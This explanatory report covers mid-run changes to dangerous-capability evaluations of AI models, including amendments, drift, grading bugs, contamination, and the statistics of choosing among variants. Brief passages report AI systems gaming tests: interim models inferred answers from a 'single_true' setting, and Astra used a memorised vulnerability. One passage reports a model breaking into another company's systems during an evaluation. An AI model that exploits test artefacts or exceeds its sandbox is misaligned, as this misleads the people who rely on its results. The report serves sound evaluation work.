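# Changing the Protocol of a Dangerous Capability Evaluation: How Often It Happens, Who Approves It and What It Does to the Result

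## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what counts as changing its protocol?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm, such as through a biological or cyber attack, or seriously help someone else do so. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests during training and before release. The results help them decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Each company has a safety framework, a published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them, that specifies which abilities would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. When a company releases a new model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report that includes the safety test results.

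An evaluation's protocol is the full set of choices about how to run it and interpret its results, from the version of the model to the score that counts as worrying. Evaluators sometimes change the protocol after testing has begun by replacing tasks, fixing bugs, writing better prompts or revising the scoring. Some of these changes make the result more trustworthy and others make it less trustworthy, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how an evaluation runs.

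### From threat model to decision

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reduce the process to four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Before any action, they score the model's attempts and compare the result with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the whole sequence for chemical and biological weapons.

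A dangerous capability evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and where an AI model would help them. Anthropic uses two. In CB-1, the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. In CB-2, which concerns new weapons, the model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Each description also serves as a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards.

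Evaluators can't test this by having a model build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic used two long planning tasks in virology, a set of virology questions with images (the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT), and a task on designing DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it used two biological sequence modelling problems, one of which 57 people had also attempted.

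The next element is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly regardless of its capability. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a saved copy of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even that copy occasionally refused or underperformed.

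Human experts rated the help they got from the model from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). For the automated tests, Anthropic compared the model's scores with thresholds above which it considers a result notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the VCT, where the threshold was the human expert average of 0.221. On the DNA task, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but even the "low concern" threshold required all ten.

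None of these numbers was decisive on its own. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models. It also concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A conclusion that a model is below a capability threshold is called a rule-out, and Anthropic holds this one "with some uncertainty". So a protocol can fix every task and grading rule and still leave a good deal of room for judgment when the developer makes a decision based on the scores.

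### Three kinds of evaluation

The industry body that several developers belong to, in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, sorts the methods into benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials.

Benchmarks are mostly automated task suites, in which software gives the model a fixed set of problems and grades the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that assessments built mainly on benchmarks can be finished within days. They are also easy to repeat, which helps in measuring how a change of protocol affected the score.

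In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and pursue whatever leads they find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this kind of testing on the company's Astra model. When tested against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

Studies with human participants measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from a model, by comparing a group that uses the model with one that uses ordinary resources such as web search. The result depends heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites two results. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial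 with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Because these were separate studies, the difference in results may have causes other than the task. Still, a team that switched from written plans to laboratory work halfway through an evaluation would change what it was measuring.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it, and the score looks the same in both cases. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an old but clear example. GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and structures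 its work, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The 5% score was accurate for the original setup, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model lacked the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations" as helping to establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot do this, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit. Such tests seem to aim for an upper bound rather than establish one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. For misuse by people,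 a weaker standard might be enough, which is that evaluators get more out of the model than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think that current evaluations don't meet this standard.

The lower bound holds only for the task as tested, and only if the model solved it without access to the answers. A model may have seen the answers in training, which is called contamination, or it may find a solution file left in the test environment. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks resemble the tasks that suit current training methods, so even a score achieved without the answers may overstate how well the model would do real work.

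An evaluation can lead to two kinds of error. In a false rule-out, the developer concludes that a model is below a threshold when it is not, and may release it without the protection it needs. In a false alarm, the developer treats a harmless model as dangerous, which delays its release or restricts legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A protocol change can make one error rarer and the other more common, so judging the change requires looking at its effect on each error, not just on overall accuracy.

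### The parts of a protocol

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". Government institutes from the network's ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, cooperate on testing methods. If a release depends on the result, the protocol must also specify when testing stops and what score triggers a decision. The changes in this table are invented.

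| Part of the protocol | A change to it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | The team tests the release candidate instead of an earlier snapshot |
| Tasks | It replaces ten questions whose answers have appeared online |
| Tools | It gives the model a web browser |
| Prompting | It rewrites an instruction that the model kept misreading |
| Number of attempts | It allows ten tries at each task instead of one |
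| Scoring | It begins to give credit for partial solutions |
| Exclusions | It discards attempts during which a server crashed |
| Stopping rule | It extends red-teaming by a week |
| Score that triggers a decision | It raises the mark from 0.80 to 0.90 |

Elicitation involves trial and error, so a good protocol allows some adjustments, and making them doesn't change it. The Network's guide suggests splitting the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, about 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result alone. An evaluator can rewrite a prompt many times on the tuning items and still follow the protocol, but rewriting it after looking at the reserved items changes the protocol. The guide lists tuning on the items used for final results among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

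### Amendment, deviation and drift

An amendment is a deliberate change to the protocol that someone has recorded and approved before it takes effect. A deviation is a departure from the protocol that nobody approved beforehand, whether accidental or deliberate. Losing half the attempts to a server failure is a deviation, and so is a sensible bug fix that an engineer makes without prior approval. The same fix would be an amendment if it had been recorded and approved first.

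Protocol drift is the build-up of changes, recorded or not, until the evaluation a team ran is no longer the one it planned. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. The Network's glossary defines elicitation and preregistration but has no entry for amendment, deviation or drift. The guide does offer a scheme for numbering versions, with major numbers for significant design changes, minor numbers for additions or adjustments, and "patch" numbers for bug fixes. It also tells evaluators who refine a protocol step by step to document what they changed, why, and how the results moved. The limited vocabulary is perhaps unsurprising, given that when NIST, the US standards agency, introduced its own draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

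Protocol drift can be measured only against a plan. In preregistration, researchers publish or time-stamp that plan before they see the data. Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers sometimes do this, but adds that it may be undesirable because flaws in a test often surface only once the evaluation is under way. That is a good reason to allow amendments, but a weaker reason to have no plan on record.

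### When, who knew, and which way

Changes differ in when they are made, who has seen the scores, and which way they push the result. The team may make a change before any scores exist, after some, or after all of them. "Mid-run" means after the first scored attempt and before the result is final, so a change made after every score is in can still be mid-run. A manager who has seen that the model is just over the threshold can steer the outcome, even unconsciously, but a programmer who repairs a grading script without knowing how the model did cannot. A change may push measured ability up, down, or in a direction that nobody can predict, and the direction doesn't show whether the change was correct. A higher score may come from better elicitation or from leaked answers, and a lower one may come from removing those answers or from taking away a tool that a real attacker would have.

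OpenAI changed how it tested its model Astra for cyber capability after seeing a score. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The change was likely to lower the score, since Astra had less chance to have memorised the newer flaws. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, and OpenAI placed it at Critical, the highest level of its framework for cyber capability. OpenAI did not say who approved the new set or when, so it is impossible to tell whether the change was an amendment or a deviation.

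Anthropic updated the VCT's software to support the "thinking" and effort settings of newer models, but kept the subject matter the same. It reported scores from both versions for two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. This was in effect a bridging run, which means running the old and new protocols on the same model to measure how much the change alone moves the score. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and they are small compared with the models' lead over the expert average of 0.221. But the two scores moved in opposite directions, so no fixed correction would convert old scores into new ones. If the threshold had been 0.57, only Opus 5 would have reached it on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new.

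Changes can also come after publication. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra system card saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves rather than what dangerous things it can do. It put the results from the new versions in an appendix.

### Task, evaluation and framework

Changes can also be made at three levels. A team can correct part of a single task, such as one question or one faulty grader. It can change a whole evaluation by altering its settings, replacing its task set, moving its mark (such as the 0.80 mark on the virology tasks), or dropping it. Anthropic intends to retire the DNA screening task, for instance, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. A company can also change its safety framework by rewriting a capability threshold or the safeguards that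 go with it. Redefining CB-1 to cover only people with doctorates, for example, would change what every test for that threshold is meant to determine.

A change at one level can affect the others. Replacing one question is a task-level repair, but a team that replaces a question every week will eventually have a new test without having decided to adopt one. When a company retires a test or changes its cutoff score, the evidence behind a rule-out changes even though the wording of the published framework stays the same.

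## How often do protocols change during an evaluation, and why?

AI developers don't publish enough information to show how often they change a protocol during an evaluation. They report some changes in system cards and policy updates but rarely publish the original plan, so readers usually can't compare it with the finished evaluation. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which the testers disclosed themselves.

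### Why there is no rate

To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many evaluations developers began and how many of those they changed after the first scored attempt. The first number includes abandoned tests and tests of models that never came out, which companies don't list. The second requires the original protocol and a record of what the team did. Medical researchers can calculate amendment rates for clinical trials because sponsors file their protocols and record the changes.

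The closest thing to a survey of AI developers covers how much they report about their evaluations. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Later that year, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 of the checklist's criteria.

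Sixteen of the criteria were each at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The write-up of any single test usually met far fewer than 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another, and Google DeepMind's best result was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues did not count protocol changes, but two of the gaps they found would hide such changes. No report gave full details of elicitation, so a reader couldn't tell whether the prompts or tools had changed between runs. No report stated concretely which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how the results would combine into a verdict.

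STREAM has no item on whether a developer changed its own protocol after testing began, though four items come close. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they set the meaningful score ranges before or after running the test, and to explain any departure from the method a benchmark's designers recommend. They also want developers to identify the model version they tested and say whether they preregistered the results that would overturn their conclusion. A company that wrote its own test could probably do all of this without mentioning that it had replaced a quarter of the questions after the first run.

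Departing from the method a test's designers recommend can change the result. OpenAI ran o3 on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI broke no rule, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released its report. But a developer that tested o1 in the easier format and o3 in the harder one would have recorded a fall from 59% to 44%, even though o3 did better than o1 when both took the harder format.

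Counting the disclosed changes wouldn't give a rate, because the count would depend on how candid each company is. If one company changed ten evaluations and reported five of the changes, while another changed five and reported them all, both would appear to have changed five.

### Late tests and a rewritten policy

In October 2024, Anthropic published the first review of its own compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four shortfalls in its testing. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes them briefly, and Anthropic (2026) describes them more fully on the page where it logs changes to the policy.

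Anthropic finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out. It said its teams used the time to improve elicitation, which would tend to raise scores and make the evaluations less likely to miss a dangerous capability. In its new policy, Anthropic clarified how to define the interval between evaluations and lengthened it to six months to avoid rushed work.

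Anthropic had also replaced the tasks it used to test autonomy. The old policy named placeholder tasks and could be read as requiring Anthropic to update the policy before using others. Anthropic removed this ambiguity from the new policy. It considered the new tasks a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It did not say what the model scored on either set, or whether anyone had seen scores before the switch, so it is unknown whether the switch raised or lowered the result.

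Some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic's examples were chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Leaving these out tends to lower the score and makes it more likely that evaluators will wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

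The last shortfall was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth in a model's abilities as the company scaled it up. Anthropic said that it could not predict capability that confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It revised the policy to note this.

Anthropic revised its policy to address three of the four shortfalls, and addressed the fourth, the missing elicitation, only by changing its practice. The revisions are defensible, since a policy that requires a prediction nobody can make isn't much use. But they change what a later reviewer would count as a deviation. Under the new interval, a round of tests that ends three days after the three-month mark isn't late, so the number of recorded deviations could fall even if the testers worked as before.

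Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, partly because the model still scored well below the thresholds. That argument is weaker for the missing elicitation than for the late tests, because some of the scores it relies on came from the under-elicited tests.

### Tests that stopped telling models apart

Anthropic's planned tests of AI research ability stopped giving a clear answer on whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold in its policy for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic replaced the tests with more subjective assessment for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", but it still concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross it.

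This changed which evidence determined the decision. The change built up from one model to the next, so it looks more like protocol drift than an amendment. It could affect the result in either direction, though people who know that a "yes" would bring extra requirements have a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to lean towards "no". Anthropic disclosed the change in the two models' system cards and on its policy page.

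As a precaution, Anthropic also committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to writing a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its policy requires a written case for any model that crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold, covering the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own and what the company has done about that risk. The reports reduce the harm from wrongly concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, because some of the work that a crossing would require is done anyway.

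OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also retired two cyber tests because they were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the top that the results no longer distinguished between them. Dropping a saturated test is unlikely to cause a false rule-out by itself, since the models were already passing it. Replacing it with a harder test and a new pass mark could cause one, because a model that passed the old test can fail the new one without having become any less capable.

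A company that replaces its tests can show whether the change affected its conclusion by reporting both the old and new results, as OpenAI did in biology. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level with three new ones, which it had been working on before it began testing Astra. In one of the old tests, software graded the model's DNA designs against another model's predictions, so a high score might not have meant that the designs would work in a laboratory. OpenAI reported the old results one last time. Astra scored 0% on one old test, where the threshold was 30%, and about 11% on the other, where the threshold was 90%. It also fell short on all three new tests and on the one that OpenAI kept, so ruling out the Critical level didn't depend on the change of tests.

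OpenAI set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called them preliminary and said it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods as it learns more.

### Mistakes in the setup and the grading

Sometimes an evaluation departs from its plan because somebody made a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested OpenAI's models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted route in, so the models had to find their own.

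A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news summary of the results, calls it a head start for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A head start raises measured ability, which makes a false alarm more likely. How much it mattered depends partly on whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. If Sol had it and still failed every time, the access was not enough on its own, and the results still show a gap between the two generations. Finding out whether the newer models could also break in from the intended starting point would take new runs.

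In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If AISI excludes the stopped run, the model succeeded in 11 of 11. If it counts the run as a failure, the result is 11 of 12, or 92%. The choice hardly matters here, but it would have determined whether the model passed if the pass mark had been 95%.

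OpenAI found several errors in its own and other people's tests while evaluating recent models. In one of the retired biology tests, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that the answer was always just one. By reading transcripts, testers discovered that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A hint like that would tend to raise the score, although Astra itself still got 0%.

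Changes that fix faulty grading are harder to assess. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol, then found that the grader was unreliable at determining whether a model had identified the intended flaw. For Astra, OpenAI had another AI agent audit each attempt, and it suggested this fix to the benchmark's maintainer. A better grader can add or remove credit for an attempt, and OpenAI did not say which happened more often.

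OpenAI also dropped an older test of AI research ability after a review showed that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Those problems would have lowered every model's score and made it more likely that evaluators would wrongly rule out the capability. Some errors are found only after publication. OpenAI released the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected its HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the runs. HealthBench covers health questions rather than dangerous capabilities, but a misconfiguration could go unnoticed in either kind of test.

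### Tests added before the verdict

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On September 1, OpenAI said it had since gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations, and now believed Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI has not published the list of tests it had planned as of August 7, so outsiders can't tell which ones it added. The added tests turned an open question into a firm classification at the higher level. Because a score is a lower bound on capability, failing a new test doesn't cancel an earlier success. Added tests are therefore less suspicious when the existing results are already worrying and the company is still looking for danger. If a company kept adding tests after a model had crossed a threshold,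 and then gave the reassuring results equal weight, it could wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

One of the tests clearly came after a score. OpenAI suspected contamination in ExploitBench, so it built a set of recent browser vulnerabilities. It later gave an example of what had worried it. In one task, Astra failed to turn the vulnerability it had been given into a working attack, then recalled a different known vulnerability and used that to take control of the program. This was poor evidence that the model could exploit a vulnerability it had never seen.

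The protocol also changed partway through OpenAI's browser test, in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Switching to a better-protected target made the task harder and the result more relevant to real attacks. But Astra already had a working attack when it began the second stage, so 12 hours is not an estimate of how long the official version would have taken from scratch.

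During the same weeks, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, August 18). The reasons were that Astra might reach the Critical level and that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI did not say in its September 1 announcement which version of the framework it had applied to Astra.

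### A model that changes under the same name

A tester can keep every prompt and scoring rule fixed and still get a different result if the company has changed the system being tested. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from different developers. A model should refuse to answer the hazardous prompts for ordinary users, but it should answer the ones that are harmless or close to the boundary.

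Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, and the model still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Over about a month, xAI's Grok 4.7's score for refusing hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. In earlier reruns, the same score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46% to 74%. Most other models' scores stayed about the same.

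SecureBio attributes the recent shifts to system-level safeguards, meaning software around the model that screens requests and answers. The number of requests this software blocked had changed for both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Anthropic had said it was reducing false positives in its safety classifiers, which is consistent with this explanation. The results changed without any developer announcing a new model, and SecureBio found the changes only because it ran the prompts again.

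These scores measure refusals, not capability. But a blocked request usually earns no marks on a capability test either, so an evaluation run through a public service could show a loss of ability when the company has only tightened a filter. Testers would then be more likely to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. A developer can avoid this by testing a saved copy of the model with the filters off, and AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled for its range. Outside testers who have only the public service can't do this, and they may not know that a filter has changed.

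Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. After the GPT-5.6 Sol card, it also changed ExploitBench's scoring slightly and moved to new infrastructure. These changes raised scores a little overall, so comparing Astra's result with the figure in the older card would overstate the gain in ability.

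A score can also change under the same rules if a model refuses more often. On some biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a conservative upper estimate. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% mark. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

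### What causes the changes

Most of the disclosed changes have one of five causes, and some have more than one. The causes differ in how they affect measured ability and in how well a team can plan for them.

| Cause | Likely effect on measured ability | Can the team foresee it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs | A repair can move it either way | It can expect some bugs, but not which ones |
| Saturated tests | A harder replacement usually lowers the score | Usually, from the previous model's results |
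| Better elicitation | It goes up | Partly, since new techniques keep appearing |
| Deadlines | It goes down if the team cuts attempts or tuning, and often up if the team takes extra time | Yes |
| A changed model | It can move either way | A developer can, but an outside tester often can't |

Contamination, like saturation, makes a high score uninformative, so the team needs new tasks. It is harder to spot than saturation, which is visible in the scores. A team may have to read transcripts to learn that a model remembered an answer.

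Deadlines are probably a more common cause than the disclosed cases suggest. McCaslin and colleagues write that evaluators inside and outside the companies often work under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors. A team that runs out of time may make fewer attempts or skip a test, and may not think of this as changing the protocol. In a rare public account of such a cut, AISI said in the Astra card that it had limited time with the model and could not complete its planned tests of how well people can monitor Astra during longer tasks that involve taking actions. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic missed a deadline by three days to improve its tests.

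Nearly all the reasons in these cases are respectable, such as fixing an error or making a test harder to pass from memory. None of the developers reported loosening a test because the result was inconvenient. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that did it would have little reason to disclose it, and outsiders would have trouble finding out without the original plan.

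## How does a mid-run change affect what the result means?

Suppose a developer gives a model 50 tasks and rules out a dangerous capability if the model solves 9 or fewer. The developer wants stronger safeguards for any model whose true success rate (its rate over a very large number of such tasks) is 20% or more. These figures are invented, but with them we can calculate how much harm a protocol change can do.

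A model with a true rate of 25% should trigger the safeguards. It solves 12.5 of the 50 tasks on average, but by chance it solves 9 or fewer in about 16% of runs. In those runs, even a team that never changes its protocol will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the safeguards.

Suppose the team can choose among four variants of the protocol, perhaps with different prompts, scoring rules or sets of tasks. All four are equally defensible, the true rate is 25% under each, and their results are independent. Each variant has a 0.836 chance of keeping the model above the mark, so the chance that all four do is 0.836⁴, or about 49%. If the team reports the most reassuring result, it wrongly rules out the model in the other 51% of cases. Each variant would have been fine on its own and nobody has faked anything, but choosing among the variants after seeing the scores adds the extra error.

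Taking the highest of four scores makes a false alarm more likely. A model with a true rate of 15% is below the developer's line, but it solves 10 or more tasks in about 21% of runs, and each of those results is a false alarm. With the highest of four scores, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 61%.

| True success rate | Error | One run | Lowest of four | Highest of four | All four pooled |
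| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | False rule-out | 16% | 51% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 15% | False alarm | 21% | 0.2% | 61% | 3% |

In the last column, the team adds the four runs together and rules the model out if it solves 39 or fewer of the 200 tasks. This makes both errors rarer, because the team uses the data from every run instead of choosing among them.

Real variants are seldom independent. If they share a model and most of their tasks, they will tend to agree, since a task far beyond the model's ability stays beyond it under a new scoring rule. If the four variants always agreed, choosing among them would leave the false rule-out rate at 16% and the false alarm rate at 21%. If they agreed completely half the time and varied independently the other half, choosing the lowest score would raise the false rule-out rate to about 34%, and choosing the highest would raise the false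 alarm rate to about 41%.

Variants can also differ systematically, not just by chance. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one AI model judge the same set of answers under 12 differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some wordings were almost always stricter, so a team that picked a lenient one would get a lower figure, and repeating the run wouldn't average this out. The range was much narrower on the subjects that matter most here, at 4.3 percentage points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, compared with 39.6 for copyright. Still, 4.3 points is about two tasks in 50, which could lower a model's score from 11 to 9. Zhang had no human ratings to compare with, so the study can't show which wording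 was right.

### Why the highest score can stand

A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a team that tries several elicitation methods should report the highest score, and a team that finds a better method mid-run has good reason to switch. The lower scores reflect poorer methods and don't make the highest score less valid.

The highest of several scores is also partly luck, which explains the 61% false alarm rate. Teams can correct for this by tuning on separate tasks from those behind the reported result, as the International Network's guide advises. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, describes the same split. If a team used the tuning tasks to choose among four equally good methods, then ran the chosen one once on 50 fresh tasks, its false alarm rate for the 15% model would return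 to about 21%.

### Looking early and stopping at a good moment

Instead of choosing among four finished results, a team can rerun the test with fresh tasks and stop as soon as it likes the answer. In the example, the chance of wrongly ruling out the 25% model is 16% with one run, 30% with up to two, 42% with up to three and 51% with up to four. With no limit on reruns, the team would eventually rule out almost any model.

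Adding tasks to a running total does less damage because the earlier results still count, but it also raises the false positive rate. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments comparing two groups with no real difference between them, where the usual statistical test should find a difference 5% of the time. If a researcher tested after collecting 20 observations per group, and added 10 more per group if the result wasn't significant, the rate rose to 7.7%. If the researcher began with 10 per group and tested after every further observation up to 50, it rose to 22.1%. According to the James Lind Library, the statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that testing ten times without adjustment raises a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Researchers running clinical trials now plan such repeated tests in advance and adjust for them.

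Simmons and colleagues also simulated other choices that researchers often make after seeing data. Choosing among two outcome measures and their average produced false positives 9.5% of the time. The rate was 11.7% for deciding afterwards whether to control for gender, and 12.6% for deciding whether to drop one of three experimental conditions. Combining all of these choices, including the single extra look, produced false positives 60.7% of the time.

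"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment in which the researchers were free to decide when to stop collecting data and which analyses to report. They found that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song. The result was statistically significant (p = .040), even though listening to a song cannot change a person's age.

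The 60.7% figure assumes a researcher who uses every freedom every time, so it is a worst case and not an estimate of how often the problem occurs. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the temptation is also usually the opposite, because the convenient result is to find nothing. But the same arithmetic applies in either direction, and it doesn't depend on bad faith. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a particular answer, both of which apply to AI developers.

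Repeated runs help a team catch dangerous failures that happen only rarely. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, repeatedly ran AI agents on simulated business software and recorded when they did irreversible damage. The most capable model did damage on only one task, in about 16% of its runs. A single run would miss the problem about 84% of the time, four runs about half the time, and 16 runs about 6% of the time. A team that cut its attempts from 16 to one to meet a deadline could still report a clean result, but it would be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

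### Chance, causes and meaning

These errors threaten statistical validity, which is whether a score is a sound estimate after allowing for chance and for the testers' choices in analysing the data. The risk is greatest when testers change the number of attempts, the exclusions, the stopping rule or the analysis.

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how much the analysis can affect a result. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

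Repairing a few broken short tasks mid-run could lower a model's measured ability, even though the model would succeed more often. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed the estimate up.

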